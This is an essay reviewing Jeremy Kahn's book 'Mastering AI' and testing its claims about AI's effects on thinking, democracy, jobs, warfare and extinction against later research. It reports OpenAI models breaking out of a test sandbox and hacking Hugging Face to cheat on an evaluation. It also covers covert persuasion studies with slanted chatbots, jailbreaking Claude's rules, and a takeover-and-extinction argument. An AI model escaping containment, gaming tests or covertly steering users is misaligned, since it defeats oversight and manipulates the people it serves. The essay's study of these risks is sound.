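# Jeremy Kahn's "Mastering AI": its argument, its proposals and how they have held up

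## What is "Mastering AI", and what does it argue?

Jeremy Kahn's *Mastering AI: A Survival Guide to Our Superpowered Future* is a book for general readers about how artificial intelligence affects people's minds, work and societies. Simon & Schuster published it in the United States on 9 July 2024, and Bedford Square Publishers published it in Britain on 1 August. Kahn wrote it to answer the questions people began asking after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. His thesis is that AI will be beneficial if companies design it, and governments regulate it, to assist people, but harmful if companies build it to replace people.

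Kahn is the AI editor of the business magazine Fortune. According to his Fortune biography, he started there in 1997, reported from New Delhi between 2007 and 2011, spent eight years at Bloomberg and returned to the magazine in 2019. He has covered AI since 2016, the year a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. He admits that his long familiarity with AI misled him about ChatGPT. It looked to him like a small step beyond InstructGPT, an OpenAI model he had written about months before, and the public's astonishment surprised him.

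Kahn has unusually good access to the industry. In *AI could deliver us a superpowered future* (2024), the newsletter announcing the book, he lists interviews with OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, and Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei. He also spoke to dozens of start-up founders, economists and philosophers, as well as to artists and executives. But the book's central argument owes more to the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum and the technology journalist John Markoff.

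The book's thirteen chapters move from AI's effects on the individual mind to its effects on society. After a short history of AI, Kahn discusses how it affects people's thinking, their relationships, their jobs, the companies that employ them and the economy. He then covers art and culture, science and medicine, the environment, democracy and weapons. He ends with the possibility of human extinction, in a chapter titled "Lights Out for All of Us" after a warning by Altman. Kahn puts the effects on thinking first because he thinks that threat gets far too little attention compared with stories about the end of democracy or the world.

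Kahn thinks much of the alarm about AI is old. People said similar things about the printing press, television and the internet, and he thinks AI differs from these only in degree when it comes to social isolation or distrust of the media. But he gives three reasons why AI is unlike earlier technologies. First, it is more general. He compares it to writing, metal smelting and electricity rather than to the telephone or the aeroplane, because people may use it to help create every later technology. Second, people have adopted it faster. By his figures, ChatGPT had 100 million users within a month, while Facebook took almost four and a half years, and this leaves people less time to adjust and to agree on rules before harm occurs. Third, AI challenges human intelligence and creativity. The steam drill beat human muscle, but people had always known animals stronger than themselves, and earlier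 software carried out procedures that people had written. In Kahn's view, nothing before AI had rivalled humans at reasoning, inventing new ways to solve problems or expressing ideas and emotions in new ways.

### From the Turing test to replacement

Kahn traces the danger of replacement to the mathematician Alan Turing's decision to judge a machine's intelligence by the quality of its output, regardless of how it produced that output. Turing proposed this in a 1948 report for a British government laboratory and turned it into a game two years later. An interrogator questions a person and a computer, each in a separate room, and receives typed answers labelled X and Y. If the interrogator cannot tell which is the machine, Turing suggested, the machine should count as intelligent. The machine had to handle everyday conversation and appear to have common sense, but it did not have to tell the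 truth, and Turing expected both players to lie.

Kahn calls the Turing test AI's "original sin". He opposed it before ChatGPT existed. In June 2022, after a Google researcher's claim that a chatbot was "sentient" made the news, he wrote in Fortune that it was time to "retire the Turing Test".

Kahn's first complaint is that a machine can win Turing's imitation game by producing the outward signs of thought. Philosophers objected to this early on. Wolfe Mays, a contemporary of Turing's at Manchester, held that a machine's cold logic was the opposite of thinking. Decades later, John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a reference book. People pass him slips of paper with Chinese characters on them, and he uses the book to look up the characters and hand back correct ones. Searle thought that the man doesn't understand Chinese, and that a computer that carries on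 a convincing conversation doesn't understand it either.

A machine passes the Turing test by fooling somebody into thinking it is human, and Kahn reports that many AI ethicists blame the test for engineers' habit of trying out their systems on people without their knowledge. Companies have entered software in games of Go and Diplomacy against unsuspecting opponents. In 2018 Google demonstrated its Duplex assistant by having it phone a restaurant and book a table, while the employee on the line believed the caller was a person.

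Turing's game sets a computer against a human it tries to equal. Researchers kept measuring their systems this way, and that matters most for the book's argument. Following Markoff's *Machines of Loving Grace*, Kahn argues that generations of researchers tried to match or exceed people at particular tasks, and so came to rate software by its potential to replace them. Recent language models have been tested on the American bar exam and the medical licensing exam, which were designed for people. If researchers had treated software's abilities as different from and complementary to people's, they would have had reason to build systems that make people better at their work. Kahn calls such a system a copilot, which helps with a job while the person stays in charge.

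This history is suggestive, but Kahn relies on it too heavily. Markoff (2024), in *Two computer scientists, two visions*, dates a split in computing to some sixty years ago, between people who wanted to expand the power of the human mind and people who wanted to replace it. Assistance therefore had supporters from early on, and Turing's game cannot by itself explain why they lost ground in AI. Money explains at least as much, because an employer who can get a task done without paying a salary has a motive to replace the worker, whether or not the software has been tested on exams. A high exam score also doesn't determine how people will use a system. Microsoft built GPT-4, one of the models that did well on such exams, into Word and PowerPoint, where it can serve as a copilot in Kahn's sense.

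In an interview for MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Risks of Too Much AI*, Kahn conceded that AI companies have no real incentive to discourage overuse of their products. A more modest version of his argument still holds and is useful. Researchers tend to build what they measure, and for seventy years they have mostly measured whether a machine can do what a person does, and hardly ever how much better a person does with the machine's help.

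### Eliza and the decisions that machines should not make

The interrogator is another weak point in Turing's game. In 1966 Weizenbaum, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), completed Eliza, the first chatbot. He had it imitate a psychoanalyst because that role helped to hide how little language it could handle. Eliza applied rules to what the user typed and looked for a matching reply among those Weizenbaum had scripted. If it found no good match, it sometimes turned the user's words into a question, or it used a stock phrase such as "Go on".

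The program was simple even for its day, but many of the students who tried it were convinced they were talking to a human therapist. Weizenbaum's secretary asked for time with Eliza and soon asked him to leave the room. Even computer scientists confided in it. The tendency to credit a chatbot with human understanding became known as the Eliza effect, and Kahn considers it still a powerful force in AI.

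Weizenbaum found the success depressing. Kenneth Colby, the Stanford psychiatrist with whom he had first planned a software therapist, thought such a program was worth having if patients found it helpful. Marvin Minsky, who founded MIT's AI laboratory, thought that brains and computers reasoned in the same way and called people "meat machines". Weizenbaum broke with both men. He argued that even two people cannot fully convey their meaning to each other in words, because no two people have lived the same life, and that a program has no life experience at all.

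In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he concluded that people should forbid computers to do certain things, even if the computers could do them as well as a person or better. He had in mind decisions with irreversible consequences, and any human function that involves "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love". He also saw that a system too complex for anyone to follow gives the people who run it a convenient way to escape blame.

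His colleagues dismissed the book as anti-scientific. Kahn thinks that most of its criticisms remain valid, and he adapts its conclusion into a plea for empathy, which he defines as one person's understanding for another, "born of lived experience". The plea is softer than the original. Where Weizenbaum wanted prohibitions, Kahn asks in his newsletter that AI should not displace human judgement and empathy from their central role where the stakes are high, and his examples run from policing and military affairs to lending and welfare. Software may advise the loan officer, on this view, so long as the officer still makes the decision and still sees the applicant as a person. (The rest of his programme, which includes a tax to discourage firms from replacing workers, raises separate questions of design.)

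Colby's reply still applies, since someone in distress may care more about relief than about the inner life of whatever provides it. Kahn allows that AI companions might ease loneliness, although he told MIT Sloan Management Review that a chatbot's empathy is "ultimately kind of a fraud". His case is stronger for the welfare office than for the companion app. A claimant whose circumstances fit no category needs an official who can recognise that the rule doesn't suit the case and who will have to answer for the result, and software can't meet either need by sounding kind.

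### Does AI only imitate?

Kahn's plea rests on a claim about what AI can do. He writes that AI excels at mimicking understanding, writing, thought and creativity, but that in most cases it is "incapable of the thing itself" and "probably always will ...". He infers that AI can extend human abilities but cannot substitute for people. This is in tension with his warning, two pages earlier, that humans may soon lose their place as the preeminent intelligence on the planet, since a mere mimic would not be much of a rival. Kahn can hold both views only if he separates what a system achieves from what goes on inside it, a distinction Turing deliberately set aside.

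Part of Kahn's evidence was that ChatGPT could answer a hard question about particle physics and then fail a logic problem that an eight-year-old could solve. This was a fair criticism of the products of the time, but a poor basis for a forecast that used the word "always". That forecast faced a severe test in mathematics in November 2026.

On 23 November Anthropic, and later the same day OpenAI, released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant put forward in 1979. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Both add up the same products of entries, but the determinant gives some of them a minus sign. Methods built from additions and multiplications can compute the determinant easily. The proofs show that for the permanent, the number of steps any such method needs becomes unmanageable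 as the table gets larger.

Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls the conjecture a central algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. He says researchers had seen it as a warm-up for that problem since the late 1970s. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks mathematical reasoning step by step. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that an internal research version of the Claude model found Anthropic's result and wrote both the 70-page paper and the formal proof, while staff helped to improve the presentation.

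This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI can produce nothing new. No proof existed to copy, and the models did more than finish what people had started. The best-known human programme in this area, Geometric Complexity Theory, uses algebraic geometry. Anthropic's proof uses essentially none, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow notes in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. The proof splits the problem into two cases with a variant of an existing mathematical tool, then settles one of them by diagonalization, which Aaronson calls "the oldest trick in the book". Even if the models only recombined existing ideas, as a sceptic could say, human mathematicians work with existing ideas too, and none of them had found this combination in 47 years.

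In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Olle Häggström (2026) recounts a fellow researcher's fallback argument that AI lacks genuine creativity because no AI has yet *posed* a question as great as the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic models had proved that conjecture, which dates from 1859, a few days earlier. Häggström calls the argument moving the goalposts. He is mostly right, since hardly any human mathematician would meet that standard either. Still, choosing what is worth asking is part of creative work, and proving somebody else's conjecture doesn't show whether AI can do it. Mathematics also suits machines unusually well because a program can check the answer, whereas nothing comparable can confirm that a criminal sentence is fair or a loan is wise.

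Understanding is harder to settle. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that a proof ought to give people insight they can share, and that a computer can check a formal proof without anyone grasping why the theorem is true. This is close to Kahn's insistence that processes matter as well as results. Their objection is weaker against Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP, because Fortnow could outline its strategy for his readers the day after it was released. The objection also concerns human understanding. A correct proof cannot settle whether the model understood it, in the sense that Searle denied to the man in the room.

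The mathematics has no bearing on lived experience or empathy. If empathy must come from having lived, software lacks it by definition, so no future result could refute this part of Kahn's claim. But for the same reason, he cannot use it to predict which jobs software will be able to do. The inference from "AI only imitates" to "AI cannot substitute for us" has failed for at least one kind of highly creative work. Weizenbaum's argument did not depend on that inference, because he assumed that machines might one day do everything better and still wanted people to keep making certain decisions.

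## What harm does Kahn expect to thinking, democracy and work?

Kahn's warnings apply whether or not AI is a mere mimic, and most grow more serious as AI improves, because people rely more on software that usually works. In his newsletter, Kahn warns that dependence on AI could weaken memory, writing and critical thinking. He also expects AI to boost misinformation, depress wages and widen inequality if companies and governments handle it badly, and he thought the AI of July 2024 was already capable of all this. Later evidence supports his fear about learning and partly supports his fear about jobs, although AI has so far hurt hiring more than pay. He seems to have worried most about the weaker kind of persuasion.

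### Thinking and social skills

Kahn fears that people will lose thinking skills they stop using, or never acquire them. Someone who has a chatbot draft every report gets less practice at working out what they think. According to one reader on Goodreads, Kahn also says that generative AI could narrow researchers' searches and leave minority views out of the results. He also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it.

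Evidence of automation bias is older than ChatGPT. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which people accepted software's advice even in simple cases where it was clearly wrong. But trusting a machine too much is different from losing the ability to do without it, which researchers can only show by testing people without the AI.

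In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers, most of them junior, to complete tasks with a programming library they had not used before. A randomly chosen half could ask an AI assistant for help, and everyone then took a quiz without it. The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, while the group without it averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes faster, a difference too small to rule out chance. Developers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to score better than those who had it write the code.

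This was a small experiment, and the quiz came straight after the task. It also tested whether people learned something new, so it doesn't show that experienced people forget what they already know. Still, it supports the more important half of Kahn's fear. Losing a skill often does little harm, as with long division, as long as the machine is reliable and somebody can tell when it goes wrong. The developers who used AI did worst at that kind of checking. Those who asked for explanations scored better, which leaves room for Kahn's hope that AI will give every student a personal tutor.

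Kahn also worries that relying on chatbots could make human relationships harder to form. A chatbot is patient and makes no demands, so time spent with one may be poor preparation for dealing with people. The same Goodreads reader reports that Kahn also expects chatbot use to make people inclined to bullying worse.

This fear is harder to test than the one about learning. If people who confide in chatbots are lonelier than others, the chatbots may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may be more likely to seek them out. To tell which, researchers would have to randomly assign people to use a companion chatbot or not, then follow their friendships for months.

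### Persuasion and democracy

Kahn fears that overly agreeable chatbots could harm democracy. *AI with hidden biases may be subtly shaping what you think*, an excerpt from the book, argues that chatbots can end up confirming a user's mistaken beliefs because companies train them to be agreeable and helpful. Kahn expected the best-known chatbots to push back against famous conspiracy theories but to give evasive answers on controversial subjects such as Israel and Palestine.

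Kahn was too generous about the first part. According to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026), researchers backed by UNESCO and University College London challenged 15 models that had given accurate answers about the climate, and all 15 eventually agreed with false claims. Climate science is a well-known subject, so a user who argues for long enough can probably get models to agree with many other false beliefs too.

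An agreeable chatbot makes people more confident in the views they already hold. Kahn also fears that an assistant could change people's views without their noticing. Mor Naaman, the senior researcher on the Cornell experiment that Kahn cites, calls this latent persuasion.

In that experiment, Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-3 that offered to continue the text whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue to one group that social media is good for society and to another that it is bad.

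Writers with a slanted assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue the side it favoured. The assisted writers wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves on average, so they had not simply accepted its suggestions. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with an assistant that favoured social media said social media was good for society, against 35% of those who had written alone. Only 10% of the people who already agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed, found its suggestions unbalanced.

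The experiment shows that latent persuasion can happen, but the researchers made it easy. They deliberately chose a strong slant, picked a topic on which few people have entrenched views, and measured opinions minutes later.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert influence in conditions closer to ordinary life. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. The first group had a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second had an ordinary chatbot. The third had an ordinary chatbot and then a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

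Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, whereas the single open conversation moved it by 21. The covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread), compared with about 0.2 for the Cornell writing assistant. Much of that difference is probably because the covert chatbot had to wait for its user to mention economic policy, while the Cornell participants had to write about the subject on which their assistant was slanted.

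Other research confirms how strong open persuasion can be. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations, most of them about British political issues. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than these debaters did. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

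The AI's advantage came largely from writing more. It replied almost at once, with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

Kahn presented hidden influence as the subtler danger, and the one people overlook. Judged by its effect on a single user, it is much the weaker of the two. But there are two reasons to keep worrying about it. Open persuasion fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The 21 points in the other experiment came from a conversation held at the end of the eight weeks, and may shrink in the same way, whereas a slanted assistant can repeat its influence for as long as people use it. (Nobody has shown that the effect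 builds up over years.)

The second reason is that a company that slants a popular assistant reaches all its users at once, even though a chatbot can't make anyone sit through a political argument. In an interview on the data company Alation's podcast, Kahn imagined the Democratic or Republican party paying OpenAI or Google to shape answers to political questions. A shift of 1 point across millions of voters could decide a close election. His concern therefore makes more sense if it is about who controls widely used assistants than if it is about how easily any individual can be misled.

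It is less clear how much people gain from knowing that a chatbot is trying to persuade them. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling participants this made the chatbot less persuasive on all 60 British policy issues tested. But in *Just the Facts* (2026), a similar warning made no detectable difference, and belief in conspiracy theories still fell by about 9 points. The AI became much less persuasive only when the researchers stopped it from using evidence and reasoned counterargument.

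Kahn also raises the more familiar fear of misinformation. He told Alation that AI makes false content cheaper to produce and potentially more convincing, and that fact-checkers will struggle to keep up. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. People's sense that the AI had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were wrong.

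Kahn also hoped that AI would talk people out of conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. The AI could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Telling the AI to use only accurate information made it much less persuasive when it argued for the conspiracy, and later corrections reversed the increase in belief. Whether AI misleads people therefore depends heavily on the instructions its operators give it.

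All these results come from people who had agreed to take part in research, unlike voters in an election. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that AI models outperformed standard campaign advertisements in survey experiments. But Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate that AI would cost a campaign $48 to $75 for each voter it persuades, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods, a saving that would be useful but not revolutionary.

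CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* described American campaigns trying out AI text messages before the 2026 midterms, sometimes to persuade voters. Yet Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is still no evidence of the laboratory effects in real politics. This counts against Kahn's bleaker predictions for democracy so far, but it doesn't prove that AI has had no influence, because small shifts in opinion are hard to trace to a cause. Nor do these experiments address his fear of deepfakes, since they used written text and not faked video or voices.

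### Wages, novices and entry-level jobs

Kahn expects AI to lower wages and increase inequality. He does not expect it to cause mass unemployment, partly because, according to the Goodreads reader, cheaper services attract more customers. If AI lowers the price of a radiology scan, people may want enough extra scans to keep radiologists busy.

Kahn also expects software to manage many workers more closely. In a passage quoted on Goodreads, he predicts that well-paid professionals will keep much of their discretion over how they work, while AI schedules other workers' shifts, sets their pace and assesses their performance. He points out that for many Uber drivers, food couriers and Amazon warehouse staff, AI is "already their manager". This prediction is among his least speculative because it only requires existing practice to spread.

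His hopes for work depend on AI copilots. He told Alation that the United States has too few accountants, and that some states were considering lower certification standards as a result. He proposes giving copilots to people with a two-year degree in bookkeeping, so that they can do some of the accounting work that public companies need. He thinks copilots could open other professions in the same way, and help people who lost good factory jobs return to the middle class.

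If a copilot lets bookkeepers do accountants' work, as Kahn hopes, more people will compete for that work, and accountants' pay may fall. The change could therefore produce some of the lower wages he fears, though the bookkeepers would still gain and clients might pay less. Kahn doesn't resolve this tension in the interview.

His host, Alation's co-founder Satyen Sangani, raised a different objection. Doctors spend years learning to sense when something is off, and an auditor without comparable training may not know which figures to check again. Kahn replied that developers could train specialised copilots on experts' tacit knowledge, the judgement they use but can't easily put into words. The software would then coach a novice as an experienced colleague would. He added that vendors should have to show that people working with a copilot do tasks such as fraud detection better, not merely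 that the software can pass an accountancy exam.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the best-known study of AI assistance by skill level, supports part of his reply. It followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Newer and less skilled agents gained most. Agents with two months' experience who had the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most skilled agents worked slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. The researchers think the assistant passed on the habits of the best agents, which is what Kahn hopes copilots will do. Agents kept some of the benefit when the software was down.

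But mistakes in customer support are easy to detect, because an angry customer soon reveals a bad answer. A fraud that an auditor misses may stay hidden for years. Sangani's objection is strongest in fields like auditing, where mistakes are expensive and slow to surface. A copilot can raise a novice's output immediately and still leave the novice unable to judge it. The developers who learned least about finding errors when they worked with AI illustrate this risk. Kahn is right to want tests of people and software together, but those tests should include cases where the software is wrong.

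His plan also depends on employers wanting to hire novices. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) tracked employment up to July 2025 using records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones since generative AI came into wide use, after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people used AI to automate tasks rather than assist with them.

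That last finding is the best support so far for Kahn's belief that it matters whether companies use AI to assist people or to replace them. In other respects the results differ from what he expected. Pay had changed little, so the harm to young people came through jobs they did not get. The evidence is observational, and other causes may have contributed, such as technology firms hiring too many people during the pandemic. The records also end well before the AI systems of late 2026.

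If the pattern continues, it threatens the AI copilots Kahn wants as well as young workers. He wants the software to learn tacit knowledge from experts and professionals to check its work. Both require experienced people, and a firm that stops hiring beginners will eventually run short of them.

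## How seriously does Kahn take AI warfare and human extinction?

Kahn treats AI warfare as a nearer danger than human extinction, a risk he calls remote but worth some effort to prevent. He thinks autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human operator, will push states towards total war. He wants people to keep the final say over military decisions, as over loans and welfare claims. The war in Ukraine has brought the kind of attacks he predicts, though mostly for other reasons. AI has advanced faster than he expected in 2024, and he has become much more alarmed in his columns.

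### Autonomous weapons and total war

A total war mobilises a whole society, and the enemy attacks at home as well as on the battlefield. In his interview with Alation, Kahn said that the United States last fought a total war in the Second World War, and that Ukraine is fighting one now. The American wars in Iraq and Afghanistan were limited because most of American society and industry took no part.

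Kahn argues that as AI-run weapons take over the fighting, armies will station fewer soldiers at the front, so their enemies will have fewer people to attack there. Destroying the machines won't achieve much while the other side can send more. An army facing remotely flown drones can at least attack the operators, even if they are thousands of miles away, but a fully autonomous weapon has no operator. He therefore expects attackers to target political leaders, military headquarters and the factories that build the weapons. They will also try to cut off the enemy's supply of chips and disrupt the training of its AI models. Kahn thinks such attacks would be the only way left to have the human impact that might end the war.

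His host, Satyen Sangani, asked whether Israel's killing of Hezbollah leaders was an example. Kahn didn't think so. He said Israel had set out to eliminate Hamas completely, and that aim alone would lead it to attack political leaders. His argument is about wars in which neither side starts with such an aim, but both gradually adopt it because they lack human targets at the front.

The war in Ukraine is the best test so far, because both armies use drones on a huge scale. Through 2025, infantry still held the front line on both sides and died in great numbers, often in drone attacks. Most of the drones had human pilots, and each army targeted the other's pilots, much as Kahn would expect.

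Attacks on the home front did come, but too early for Kahn's explanation to account for them. Russia began systematically bombing Ukraine's power grid in October 2022, when soldiers and artillery still did most of the fighting. Ukraine later sent long-range drones against Russian oil refineries and arms factories. In June 2025 it also attacked bomber bases with small drones that its agents had smuggled into Russia and launched from trucks near the airfields. Ukraine still had plenty of Russian soldiers to attack. It chose these targets because they funded or supplied the invasion, and because cheap drones had brought them within reach.

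The chip supply fits Kahn's account least well. Russia depends heavily on foreign chips, and Ukraine can't bomb factories in countries it is at peace with. Ukraine's allies have used export controls instead.

AI may still bring total war closer, but more likely because it makes distant targets cheaper to hit, which would be true even if armies kept their soldiers. Nobody has yet fought the war Kahn describes, between two armies that have replaced most of their troops with machines. Even in such a war, a government that had lost its machines might prefer to make peace, as Russia did in 1905, a few months after Japan destroyed its fleet at Tsushima. Nuclear weapons would also discourage attacks on an enemy's capital.

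According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), states meeting in Geneva on 21 November 2026 agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft the rules, but the states did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The decision doesn't require any state to give up a weapon. If the final rules did require a human operator for every weapon, they would weaken the dynamic Kahn fears, because armies would again have enemy operators to attack.

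### The intelligence explosion

Kahn's chapter on extinction draws on two mathematicians. I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a still better one. Good called this an intelligence explosion. Vernor Vinge, who also wrote science fiction, popularised a similar idea in 1993 as "the Singularity". Kahn explains that Vinge expected such machines to become conscious and, unlike Good, thought they would be extremely hard to control. Vinge thought a superintelligence would not be humanity's tool, just as people are not the tools of rabbits.

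Whether an intelligence explosion happens depends on how hard each improvement is. Suppose an AI system takes a year to design its successor, and each successor needs half as long as the one before. The total design time stays under two years, however many generations follow. But if each successor needs twice as long, because the easy improvements have run out, progress keeps slowing. Building chip factories and running experiments also takes time, and more intelligence can shorten that time only so far.

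AI companies already use AI to speed up their own research. In September 2026 Kahn reported in Fortune that OpenAI had described how AI was accelerating its work, even as its chief scientist warned of growing dangers and hoped the industry would slow down. This acceleration could be the early stage of an intelligence explosion, or AI could just be a useful research tool. Telling the two apart would require knowing whether each generation of AI shortens the work on the next by more than the last one did.

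### Kahn's forecast for AGI

Kahn told Alation in autumn 2024 that he didn't expect an intelligence explosion any time soon. He thought AGI was probably possible, but not within the next five years, the period he had in mind for the book. Some people at the leading laboratories had told him they were certain it would arrive within five years, and a few thought it could take only two or three.

Kahn expected AI to progress as self-driving cars had. Most people still had to drive, but their cars helped them more each year, and a few places already had driverless cars. AI would likewise take over more of a task in small steps while a person stayed in charge. One reason was that models need far more examples than a person does to learn a subject, and he thought human-level intelligence should include learning efficiently. The other was that models make things up, so he thought they could not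 completely replace people soon.

For about a year, this caution looked sensible. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) found more hedging than confidence when industry figures talked about AGI. But *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) lists Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark among those who say the Singularity has begun. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind puts humanity in its "foothills". Kahn thinks whether they are right is a matter of interpretation, but he says the "extraordinary acceleration of change" is no longer up for debate.

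Part of his evidence comes from the payments company Stripe. From January 2026, the number of companies incorporated through its service more than doubled, and sign-ups to Stripe itself rose 50% in a year. The typical new customer was also earning 50% more than its 2025 counterpart had at the same stage. Across the United States, the number of one-person firms has jumped 20% since 2025, while the formation of larger firms has stayed roughly flat. The Nasdaq Economic Institute attributes the rise to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision and let a founder run a business without staff. The rise may have other causes, since people who lose their jobs also start businesses. The mathematics is stronger evidence because it shows directly what the models can do. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers on more than 370 open problems.

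Kahn's forecast runs until late 2029 and could still prove correct, especially as he counts only systems that learn efficiently as AGI. But his comparison with self-driving cars has held up poorly. Progress has been much faster than it suggested in fields with a reliable way to check answers, because an AI working on a proof can fail thousands of times in private and publish the attempt that succeeds, whereas a self-driving car has to get every journey right the first time.

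Kahn is still right that models learn less efficiently than people, since they train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. This makes them expensive to train but doesn't limit what they can do afterwards, and a company can copy a trained model as often as it likes. Inefficient learning matters more when there is little data to learn from, as with a new job or an unusual firm.

The point about errors has held up better. In a March 2026 column for Fortune, Kahn argued that AI agents were becoming more capable but that their reliability was lagging behind. That unreliability still gives employers a reason to keep people in charge when mistakes are serious and hard to spot. It is less reassuring about catastrophe, because an unreliable system can do a lot of damage if people give it enough freedom.

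### Alignment and the question of who writes the rules

Kahn gives an everyday example of the alignment problem: you ask an AI assistant to book a trip to Rome, and it buys first-class flights and a hotel room at $1,000 a night. The assistant has carried out your request in a way you didn't want. It could avoid such mistakes by asking permission at every step, but then it would be too annoying to use. Kahn expected companies to face this trade-off within two years.

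In July 2026 Kahn and Emily Forlini reported a more serious case in Fortune. OpenAI models had secretly broken out of a secure test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Like the travel assistant, the models pursued the goal they had been given by means their developers did not want.

One proposed remedy is constitutional AI, which Anthropic developed for its Claude models. Anthropic writes a set of principles, and during training the model drafts an answer, criticises it against one of them and rewrites it. Anthropic then trains the model on the rewritten answers. Next, the model compares pairs of answers and judges which follows the principles better, and these judgements guide further training. Kahn told Alation that the method worked fairly well, and that Claude seemed harder than other systems to talk into breaking its rules, though people could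 still do it.

He was more troubled by who gets to write the constitution. Anthropic wrote the first one itself, then polled Americans about the principles they would want. By Kahn's account, about two-thirds agreed on principles that gave weight to group interests and to not offending minorities. The other third strongly disagreed and wanted an AI that put individual freedom first and told the truth even when it offended people. Kahn added that countries differ in this way too, and wondered whether each user might one day supply their own constitution.

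Personal constitutions would suit people who disagree about politeness or politics, but they would not work for the most dangerous requests, because someone who wanted help with a weapon would write a constitution that allowed it. Some rules have to apply to everyone, so somebody has to choose them, and Kahn is right to doubt that a single company should. In raising the question, he also assumes that a model will follow its constitution, and if training can't ensure that, choosing better authors won't help.

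### The case that superintelligence would kill everyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that training cannot ensure it. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, and their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) presents the strongest popular case against Kahn's view that the risk of extinction is "remote". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) sets out their argument and replies to it.

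They begin by claiming that someone will build superintelligence if nobody stops them. Companies are trying to, they expect large profits from it, and no law of physics makes silicon inferior to brains. Developers grow a modern model by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, rather than writing it line by line, and nobody can read those numbers to find out what the model will do. Training a system to succeed at hard tasks also trains it to pursue goals, in the sense that a chess program behaves as if it wants to win.

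Those goals may not be the ones the developers intended. Evolution favoured people who survived and had children, yet people ended up craving ice cream. An AI trained to be helpful could likewise end up with strange goals that nobody notices until it meets a new situation. It would have little reason to keep people around, even if it didn't hate them. If it thought thousands of times faster than people and could copy itself in minutes, they would lose any conflict with it. Yudkowsky and Soares add that humanity may get only one attempt, because engineers can't be sure that what they learn from testing an AI too weak to kill everyone will apply to one strong enough to do so.

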